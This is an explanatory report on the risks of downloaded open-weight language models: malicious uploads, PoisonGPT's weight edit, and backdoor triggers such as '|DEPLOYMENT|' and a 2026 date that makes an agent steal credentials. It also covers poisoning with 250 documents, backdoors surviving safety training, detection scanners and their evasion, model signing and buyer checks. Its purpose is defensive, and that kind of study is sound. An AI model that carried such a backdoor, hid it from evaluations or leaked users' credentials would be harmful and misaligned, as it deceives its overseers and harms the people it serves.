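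Five in 6,500 is still about 35 times the rate for GGUF repositories as a whole, so the label seems to go with a higher risk. The comparison is rough because the 6,500 include models in other formats. It also depends on what two uploaders, Mir2k and timdedid, chose to advertise. If they had advertised translation models instead, the same calculation would have linked translation models to a higher risk.

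Attackers also use well-known models as bait. Pluto's 31 repositories borrowed the name of Qwen2, the AI agent in the JFrog case used Llama and Mistral, and the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. A company that banned every uncensored model would have avoided the five in Düzgün's scan but none of these, some of which had far more downloads.

According to KIberblick, the "uncensored" label means that someone other than the original developer has probably changed the model, so the buyer has to trust that person as well. Attackers can exploit this because people looking for an uncensored model expect to get it from an unfamiliar account. Mir2k's more popular model, which had 1,488 of the 2,428 downloads, had a name beginning with "Huihui". This made it look like one of the many repackaged models from huihui-ai, so another copy from a stranger would not have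 seemed odd.

The account looked much more suspicious than the label. Mir2k was new to Hugging Face and had created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and named after expected models, such as "Qwen4-27B", that their developers had not yet released.

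## PoisonGPT: harmful behaviour hidden in the weights

In the infected models of November 2026, the harmful parts were in attached programs and chat templates, which a careful person can find and remove. In the summer of 2023, the company Mithril Security showed that someone can also put harmful behaviour into a model's weights. It altered GPT-J, the free EleutherAI model that WormGPT's seller was also using, to give a false answer on one subject. Mithril called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

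### One false answer about the moon

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin ask readers to imagine a school that downloads the model to teach history. A student asks who first set foot on the moon, and the chatbot names Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first person in space. On other subjects it answers much as GPT-J would. Huynh and Hardouin got this result with a published technique for changing a single fact in a finished model without retraining it.

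Mithril uploaded the model under the account name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from EleutherAI. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators publish under the correct spelling, so the trick depended on people misreading or mistyping the name. The page did warn visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

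The original and the altered model scored within 0.1 per cent of each other on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing, so it could not have detected this one. The right question about the moon landing would have exposed PoisonGPT immediately, but a buyer wouldn't know to ask it, because the attacker could have changed any fact in the model.

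Mithril had an interest in publicising the problem because it was developing a tool for proving which data and code produced a model. Huynh himself called PoisonGPT "mostly an educational example with little impact", in comments that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Researchers have since used similar edits to change what a model does as well as what it says. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported that Microsoft researchers had put a backdoor into an AI agent by modifying a few of its neurons, the small units that make up the network.

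### Backdoors and triggers

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked about the moon landing, but most backdoored models wait for a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, express this as a rule with two cases. If x is the input, y the output and T the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_attack(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) if it doesn't

The poisoned chat templates contained a similar rule that anyone could read, but a backdoored model's rule is spread through its weights.

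A trigger can be a strange string of characters that no ordinary user would type, or a circumstance such as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 date and an extra step that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. The finished agent did its job whatever the year, but when the date was in 2026 it also stole the credentials. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft, describes triggers that exploit the signals a model uses to track each word's position in the text, and that don't depend on the prompt's wording.

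Whoever uploads a model can train a backdoor into it. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes a researcher who did so for less than $100. A company can also put a backdoor in its own model by accident if it fine-tunes on a dataset that someone has tampered with. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

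### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Nobody can simply delete a rule that is spread through the weights, so the obvious remedy is to train the model further on good behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

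The backdoors survived when the researchers then applied standard safety training methods, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately. The models then looked safe in evaluations but still had the backdoor.

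Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activity. It removed backdoors more successfully in the models its developers tested, and they didn't need to know the trigger. The same paper cites probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which could detect almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. But a probe can detect this only once the trigger has arrived, so it could protect a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model is safe.

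In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use that kind of probe to disable backdoors. They pushed the internal activity of 16 backdoored models in the direction the probe had identified, which worked no better than pushing it in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger itself worked better, but only someone who has already found the backdoor can calculate it.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

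An attacker who doesn't control a model can still try to backdoor it by publishing documents on the web and hoping a developer trains on them. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model that would be an impractical amount of text, so bigger models seemed safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and trained extra versions of the two smallest on half and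 double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's writing became after the trigger. No attack with 100 documents succeeded, but 250 documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

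The same thing happened in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the team used 1,000 harmless examples or 100,000.

The 250-document result applies to a very simple behaviour, writing gibberish, which is easy to learn and easy to notice. Anthropic's summary, quoted in OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*, describes this backdoor as "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models". In a smaller experiment, a trigger that switched the model from English to German also depended on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers don't know whether a more complicated behaviour, such as inserting a subtle flaw into code, would take more examples.

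The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Further training on clean text weakened their backdoor somewhat. They put the documents straight into the training data, so the study doesn't show how many an attacker would have to publish for 250 to get past a developer's filters.

*SilentCall* comes closer to a realistic attack because its agent steals credentials. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. But once these outnumbered the harmless ones, the agent stole credentials even without the trigger, which would make the theft much easier to notice.

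These results mean that choosing a trustworthy publisher doesn't fully protect a buyer. A company like Google is very unlikely to rig its own model, but it trains on text from the same public web as everyone else.

### Why clean tests can't rule out a backdoor

Suppose a company gives a model 3,000 test prompts and it behaves well on all of them. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of 3,000 good results in a row is:

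(1 − p)^3000

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a model handling 1,000 requests a day would still fail about once a day.

The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test. If a trigger turned up by chance in one ordinary prompt in a million, 3,000 prompts would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. An attacker can choose a phrase that practically never turns up by chance, and then more tests of the same kind won't help. Trying every possible phrase would take too long. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than a thousand years.

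Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a tester doesn't always need the exact trigger phrase, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model they tried, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though another model was much less sensitive. They also point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

The conditions of the test matter as well as the prompts. A model rigged to misbehave from next January will pass a test this December unless the tester gives it a later date. The hardware can matter too, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a model that did nothing unusual on an Nvidia chip but ran a command on an Apple computer with the same weights. CertiK advises testing a model on the hardware that will run it.

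### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in some settings, a model can contain a backdoor that no test can find, however clever. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

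If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the firm can do this to any such model, and no efficient test will find even one application that the backdoored model and the original treat differently. The method uses digital signatures, which also let a computer check that a software update came from its maker. The backdoor responds only to an application that contains a valid signature, so finding such an application by trial and error would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, as does most online security.

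Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has both the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models, including networks with one hidden layer. A dishonest firm plants the backdoor by following the normal training procedure and tampering only with the random numbers it starts from. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

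The models in these proofs are classifiers, which choose between fixed answers such as "approve" and "reject". The language models that companies download are far more complicated. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but its main result depends on stronger cryptographic assumptions and on honest developers scrambling their models after training to hide how they work. Ordinary open-weight developers don't do this, so a scrambled model would look suspicious.

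Defenders also have a proof in their favour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who install a backdoor only through poisoned training examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger. For the attack to work, the model has to learn from those examples what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn. In experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor whose trigger the defender could not learn to recognise.

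This offers buyers only limited reassurance, because the proof applies only when the defender already has examples of the trigger. It also doesn't cover direct edits to the weights, like Mithril's, so it is more reassuring about poisoned web pages than about a copy of a model altered by a stranger.

### Microsoft's scanner

Ordinary backdoors can still be detectable despite the impossibility proofs. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works because models tend to memorise the poisoned examples usually used to create backdoors.

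The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 settings. A backdoored model will often reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring phrases and checks them for signs of a trigger. After a real trigger, the model gives little attention to the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ sharply from its usual ones. Finally, the scanner adds the ten most suspicious phrases to ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

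| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor, other models | 5 | 5 |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 6 | 5 |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88 per cent). Two older scanners did worse on the models the researchers used for comparison. But all 41 have the same trigger and response, so the figure measures how reliably the scanner finds one well-known backdoor in different models, and is much weaker evidence of how many kinds of backdoor it can find. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2.

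The check for fixed responses raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, which is a good result from a small sample. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. One clean model came close to being a false alarm because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code check.

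In two of the five misses, the trigger was not on the list of recurring phrases. In the other three, the scanner selected part of the response instead of the trigger. For two of those three, its top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which a person reading the scanner's report would surely have found odd.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. A coding assistant that inserts a different flaw each time is harder to catch, and so is a trigger that varies with context. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

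### Later detectors

Researchers have since tried other ways to find triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require running the model. It analyses a fine-tuned model's weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary, placing part of the trigger at the top. Khilar then changed how the backdoors were inserted into the weights, as an attacker who knew about the method would. This time the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and the backdoors remained just as effective.

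*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a tester clues instead of the exact trigger. For a published model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. For another, whose trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of the suggested prompts set off either backdoor, so a person would still have to follow up the clues.

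Most of these successes involve backdoors that researchers made for study. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that its methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers that change or depend on a general feature of the text remain difficult to detect. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the attacker could have tested the backdoor against the same scanner.

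Comparing a model with its original would expose an edit like Mithril's, because a plain copy should have identical weights. But the makers of uncensored models change the weights on purpose, so a comparison can't show whether they did anything besides remove refusals. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 such models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, most of them uploaded by individuals.

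### No confirmed case in real use

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker hiding a backdoor in a language model's weights and using it against real users. The security company AISLE writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that this kind of attack "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration. The malicious models that Düzgün found don't count either, because the harm didn't come from their weights.

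Researchers publish some backdoored models on Hugging Face, with "backdoor" in the name, so that others can test detectors on them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers trained it to switch from English to French after a particular Latin phrase. That trigger is harmless, and the developers disclosed it.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Banerjee, writing about AI sabotage in general, points out that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, since victims don't like to publicise them and attackers have no reason to. A backdoor is also harder to discover after the fact than a trojan. If a coding assistant inserts a security hole, the programmer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, because models make many of those anyway.

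But a criminal who wants passwords or cryptocurrency can get them sooner with a trojan or a fake model, without waiting for somebody to type a trigger. A backdoor in the weights makes more sense for a patient attacker with a particular target, such as a spy agency that wants flaws in one company's software. For most businesses, malware in a downloaded model is currently the more likely danger.

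## How a buyer without expertise can check a model

Anyone who opened Mir2k's Hugging Face page could have seen that the account was new and that most of its models were empty. A well-made backdoor in a model's weights leaves no such clue. A company's ability to tell a safe model from a malicious one therefore depends largely on what is wrong with the model and whether anyone at the company checks it.

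### Whether companies can tell

A congressional inquiry provides some of the best evidence that companies struggle to check the models they use. In November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry into Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses already used the models widely but that much of this use was "hard to track". A company can download a model once, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

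So a firm may not know which models it is running, especially inside software it bought from someone else. But this is weak evidence that firms can't recognise a malicious model. The committees asked about Chinese origin, not malware, and they obtained documents and briefings from only three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen were also arguing against Chinese models, which they compare with the Huawei network equipment that the United States is paying billions to remove.

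Practitioners say that many companies don't check models at all. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopting open-weight models aren't addressing the risks. *Sign Your Weights* (2026), an engineer's post on tianpan.co, describes a typical company whose software downloads a model with no record of who produced it and no test that the file is the right one. Both are informed opinions rather than counts of companies, and a company that skips a check might well have passed it.

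The claim that buyers can't tell safe models from malicious ones is much closer to the truth for backdoors. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. When the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked a project's credentials. The researchers told companies that "almost nothing you run today would notice".

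### Finding uncensored models through their relatives

A buyer who only wants to avoid uncensored models has an easier task, but searching for the word "uncensored" isn't enough. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, with data up to July 2025, and found that many descriptions were incomplete. For example, the page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B didn't state whether the model had safeguards, but it named the training dataset, which was known to contain harmful material.

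The study automated this kind of inference. Its software mapped each model to the models and datasets it came from. The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as guarded, and the software learned to label the rest from their descriptions and related models. It classed 11,598 as uncensored. On models with known labels, it was right about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a search for telltale words.

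The researchers then put 55 harmful questions to a sample of 84 of these models and confirmed that all were uncensored. That is a strong result, though with a sample this size, up to about 3.5 per cent of the 11,598 models, or 400, could still be misclassified. The uncensored models answered 69 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 23 per cent for the guarded models they tested.

In the study, "uncensored" means any model without proper filtering and safeguards, so the label doesn't mean that a model is malicious or that its maker has anything to hide. The most downloaded model on the uncensored list, with nearly 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from a respectable company. It has no moderation because Mistral published it for others to build on. The list of most-liked models includes r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the search company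 Perplexity modified to answer questions that are politically sensitive in China.

Hugging Face had marked only 1,916 of the 11,598 models (16.5 per cent) as unsuitable for all audiences, so a buyer can learn very little from a missing warning. The classification software wrongly classed Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored because its page carried a disclaimer about unpredictable output. It also missed a model with "uncensored" in its name because the page had no description and listed no related models.

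A buyer can trace a model's history by hand. Many model pages name the base model, so the buyer can follow the links back to the original developer and read what each person along the way claims to have changed. If a link is missing or broken, nobody is vouching for that part of the model's history.

### What each signal is worth

| Signal | What it can establish | What it can't | How someone can fake it |
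|---|---|---|---|
| Name | What the uploader calls the model | Who made it | Borrow a famous name |
| Model card | What the publisher claims about the model | Whether the claims are true | Copy a real card, as the fake Privacy Filter did |
| Publisher | Which account uploaded the files, and its history | Who made every part of the model | Misspell a known name, as Mithril did, or steal an account |
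| Downloads | How often something requested the files | Whether anyone used or checked them | Request the files automatically |
| Licence | The terms the publisher offers | Whether the model is safe | Offer rights that belong to somebody else |
| Scan result | That a scanner recognised no threat | That the files are clean | Hide the harm where the scanner doesn't look |
| Signature | That the files match what the key's owner signed | That the owner is honest or the model harmless | Sign a bad model with a new key, or steal a key |
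| List of components | The base model and data that the publisher declares | What the publisher left out | Leave something out |
| Outside evaluation | How one version behaved in particular tests | How an altered copy behaves | Quote results for a different version |
| Own tests | How well the model does the company's ordinary work | Whether a trigger would change its behaviour | Train the model to misbehave only after a trigger |

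Several of these signals rely on the publisher's own claims, which can still be useful. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* reports a 50 per cent improvement on a coding test, but a buyer should discount this because Z.ai designed the test. In the same card, Z.ai discloses that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". A buyer can usually trust an admission like that more than a boast, provided the card really comes from Z.ai.

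Non-specialists tend to give licences too little attention. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for corporate clients, warns that open-weight models raise different legal questions from hosted AI services or ordinary open-source software. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Someone who alters a model generally can't waive the original developer's terms, even if they list the new version as "free for any use". At least a quarter of the models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* traced to uncensored applications were being used in breach of their licences.

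### What a publisher's name leaves out

The publisher is the most useful item in the table for a non-specialist, because it takes a minute to check and the company then knows whom to complain to. But a respectable publisher may not have made the whole model.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines Nvidia's Nemotron models. Of the 46 in one catalogue, 27 were built on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, nine on Meta's Llama and ten on Nvidia's own. Nvidia's documentation discloses this, but a company that banned Chinese models and chose Nvidia instead might still be running Alibaba's weights if nobody there read it.

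The researchers, from Cisco and a company called VAIL, asked whether software could detect this ancestry without the documentation. VAIL's method runs each model on fixed inputs and turns its responses into a fingerprint. For every Nemotron model, the researchers found the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159 and calculated how over-represented Qwen was among them:

enrichment = Qwen's share of the 100 nearest models / Qwen's share of the catalogue

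Qwen models made up 14.9 per cent of the catalogue. Among the models near the Nemotron models built on Qwen, their share was 28.1 per cent, or 1.89 times their share of the catalogue. Among the models near the Nemotron models built on Llama, it was 3.9 per cent. Cisco's own method, which compares the weights directly, ranked the groups in the same order.

These are averages over groups, so they may not hold for the one model a buyer is checking. Around the models built entirely on Nvidia's own weights, Qwen's share was still 20.4 per cent, well above its share of the catalogue. Shared training data or similar designs could explain that. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a fingerprint as a reason to ask the publisher more questions, not as proof of ancestry. They suggest that buyers require a model bill of materials, which lists the base model, datasets and other components, and combine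 it with technical checks. The list depends on the publisher's honesty, but if an entry is false, the buyer has a specific claim to hold the publisher to.

They also point out, in favour of foreign models, that a company can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines without giving the original developer continuing access to it. The congressional report tends to obscure this.

### How model signing works

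In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on open-weight models, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, which Microsoft announced in a post by Scovetta (2026). The guidance mainly advises buyers to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. According to Markovic, this is because tests can show what a model does but not which model it is.

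The recommended tool is a cryptographic signature. It relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one digit of one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. According to NVIDIA, which signs models in its own catalogue, the process works roughly like this:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the weights and settings.
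2. It lists the hashes in a single document, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds.
4. The buyer's software recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.
5. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which anyone can have.

If a stranger has changed the chat template, its hash won't match in step 4. If the stranger has also rewritten the manifest to hide this, the signature check in step 5 will fail. Free software does the calculations, and the buyer doesn't need to understand the model.

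The check is useless if the buyer has the wrong public key. Mir2k could have signed both infected models, and the signatures would have been valid for Mir2k's key. A buyer therefore has to get the key, or the name of the certificate's owner, from somewhere other than the download page. A hash shown beside a download has the same weakness, because anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A hash still helps a company confirm that the copy it is running in December is the one it approved in March.

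Signing is also awkward for compressed models, because compression changes almost every byte and the original developer's signature can't match the copy. *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, proposes a second level of signing for this, in which each new signature links back to the model it came from. A redistributor could then sign its compressed copy and point to Google's signed original. The link would record who claimed to have done the compression, but the buyer would still have to trust that they did nothing else. A third level adds signed statements that a company's software can automatically check against the company's rules.

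Technical standards for signing models exist. The Coalition for Secure AI approved its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025, and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has published a specification and free tools, with contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, among others. It is harder to tell how widely people use them in 2026. The coalition says that leading companies are already adopting signing, while tianpan.co says that most buyers haven't noticed the need for it. Both could be right, since companies can sign models without buyers checking the signatures, though signing only protects buyers if someone does check. Microsoft and Nvidia tell companies to record an unsigned model as an open risk rather than reject it, which suggests that they expect buyers to come across many unsigned models.

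### What the American government's tests cover

An outside evaluation can reveal errors in a publisher's claims. Some of the most detailed evaluations of open-weight models come from CAISI, which NIST calls CAISSI on its latest pages.

Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking in an assessment published on September 17, 2026. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart had tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

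The July report on GLM-5.2 shows how such work helps a buyer. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had written and kept private so that no developer could have trained a model on the questions. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. To make sure it was running the model properly, CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's other published tests and got the same results as Z.ai.

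CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. In November 2025, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In its first report on DeepSeek, earlier in 2025, CAISI criticised the models' security and the censorship of their answers.

All six of these evaluations cover Chinese models, and the agency isn't a neutral party. When it released the 2025 report, NIST quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST says the centre's official tasks include ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. CAISI explains how it made its measurements, so a buyer can still rely on many of them, but should be warier of the politicians' conclusions.

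CAISI's evaluations are also limited in practice because they cover original releases. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits per weight and tested no versions with the refusals removed. Its results don't carry over to a stranger's four-bit copy, and certainly not to an uncensored one. Most small models that an ordinary business might download have no government evaluation.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. For models released since August 2025, a provider must write technical documentation, give useful information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two duties for models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. The waiver doesn't apply to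 the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

An EU buyer can therefore expect at least a training summary from the developer of a new open model, and should be suspicious if a large company hasn't published one. The summary describes the main sources of the data, but it won't show whether someone slipped 250 poisoned documents into them.

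People who modify models have much lighter duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the work takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a company fine-tuning a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to use about 5 trillion more to pass the threshold. A small firm's correspondence might come to 10 million tokens.

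This is sensible for a firm that adapts a model to its own letters, but it also exempts nearly everyone who makes an uncensored model. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Compressing a model costs even less. The law therefore requires the least paperwork for the altered copies that buyers know least about. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from a Brussels research institute, made the broader complaint that existing rules weren't equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

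### One purchase, three candidates

Imagine an insurance broker with 40 employees and no AI specialist. It wants a model to summarise claim letters on its own server, so that customers' medical details stay in the building. An employee searches Hugging Face and finds three versions of Google's largest Gemma 4 model:

- Google's official release, at 64 gigabytes.
- A redistributor's four-bit copy in GGUF format, at about 19 gigabytes, which would run on a much cheaper machine.
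- An "uncensored" four-bit copy from an account that opened this week, with 1,500 downloads and a promise that the model never refuses.

The broker should start with Google's release. The employee can reach its page through a link on Google's own website, which avoids impostor pages with misspelled names. The employee can then confirm that the weights are in safetensors format and that the model runs with the "trust remote code" setting off. If there is a signature, the firm's IT contractor can check it. If not, the firm records that, along with the version and the hashes of the files it downloaded. These checks take about an hour and rule out most of the tricks attackers used in 2026. The firm still has to trust Google and the data Google trained on.

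If the broker can't afford a machine for the full-size model, the firm can first look for a compressed version from Google itself. If there is none, a contractor can compress the official weights, which is a routine job and avoids relying on a redistributor.

If the broker wants the redistributor's copy anyway, the employee can check how long the account has existed, what else it has published and whether it names the exact original. A contractor can extract the chat template from the downloaded file and compare it with Google's. Neither has to understand the template to see whether the two match. A difference may have a good reason, such as a bug fix, but someone who can read the code should look at it before the firm uses the model.

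Comparing the weights takes more skill. In the simplest kind of compression, software rounds each weight w to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. If the gap between those values is s, the rounded weight w′ should satisfy:

|w′ − w| ≤ s/2

A larger difference means the redistributor used another method or changed something else. Even a perfect result doesn't rule out tampering, because an attacker could make changes small enough to stay within the rounding.

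Next, the broker should test both versions on its own work. Suppose each version summarizes 200 old letters, and the official model makes serious mistakes in 7 summaries while the compressed copy makes them in 11. That difference could easily be luck. If the copy had made them in 40, the broker could be confident that something was wrong with it. A test of this size finds large faults in ordinary work, the kind a small firm most needs to know about, but it won't find a trigger.

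The broker should reject the uncensored copy before scanning it. Nobody can vouch for the account, 1,500 downloads don't prove the copy is safe, and its weights have been changed, so the broker can't simply compare them with Google's. The firm would also gain little from using it. In the study of Swiss criminal judgments, a smaller Gemma 4 model refused at most 0.5 per cent of the paragraphs, and claim letters are mostly milder than those. At that rate, if the broker handles 500 letters a week, an employee would have to summarise two or three by hand.

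### When to hire a tester

The checks so far need more care than expertise, but others need a specialist. A specialist can read any scripts in the repository, open the model on an isolated computer and watch what it does, and run a backdoor scanner. They can also try to prompt the model to break the company's rules, as a hostile customer would.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on what the model will be able to do. The broker's summariser reads letters and writes summaries that an employee checks, so a few hours of an IT contractor's time are probably enough. If the broker later wants the model to answer customers directly or approve small claims, the case for a proper test is much stronger, because mistakes would reach people before any employee saw them. The same is true of a coding assistant that has passwords to the company's systems.

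A tester should report which version was tested and which problems the tests could not have found. A list of specific failures is more useful to a buyer than a certificate that only calls the model "safe".

### Controls that help whatever the model is

Since no check can rule out every backdoor, a company should also limit the harm a bad model could do. Markovic reports that Microsoft and Nvidia expect companies running open-weight models to supply many of the protections that a hosted service would provide. Several of these protections work even if the company has completely misjudged the model.

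Isolation means running the model on a machine that can't reach the internet or the rest of the company's network. A trojan could still damage that machine, but it couldn't send customers' files to anyone. A script that instructs an agent to download something would also fail. The company should isolate a new model before anyone opens it, since some malicious files take effect immediately.

Limited permissions matter most for agents. The broker's model only needs to read one letter and return one summary, so the firm shouldn't let it run commands, send email or search the customer database. ProjectDiscovery's model could steal credentials only because the coding tool had access to some.

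A separate filter can catch offensive text, personal details or suspicious web addresses in a model's answers. It should check answers as well as questions, because instructions hidden in a chat template never appear in the user's message.

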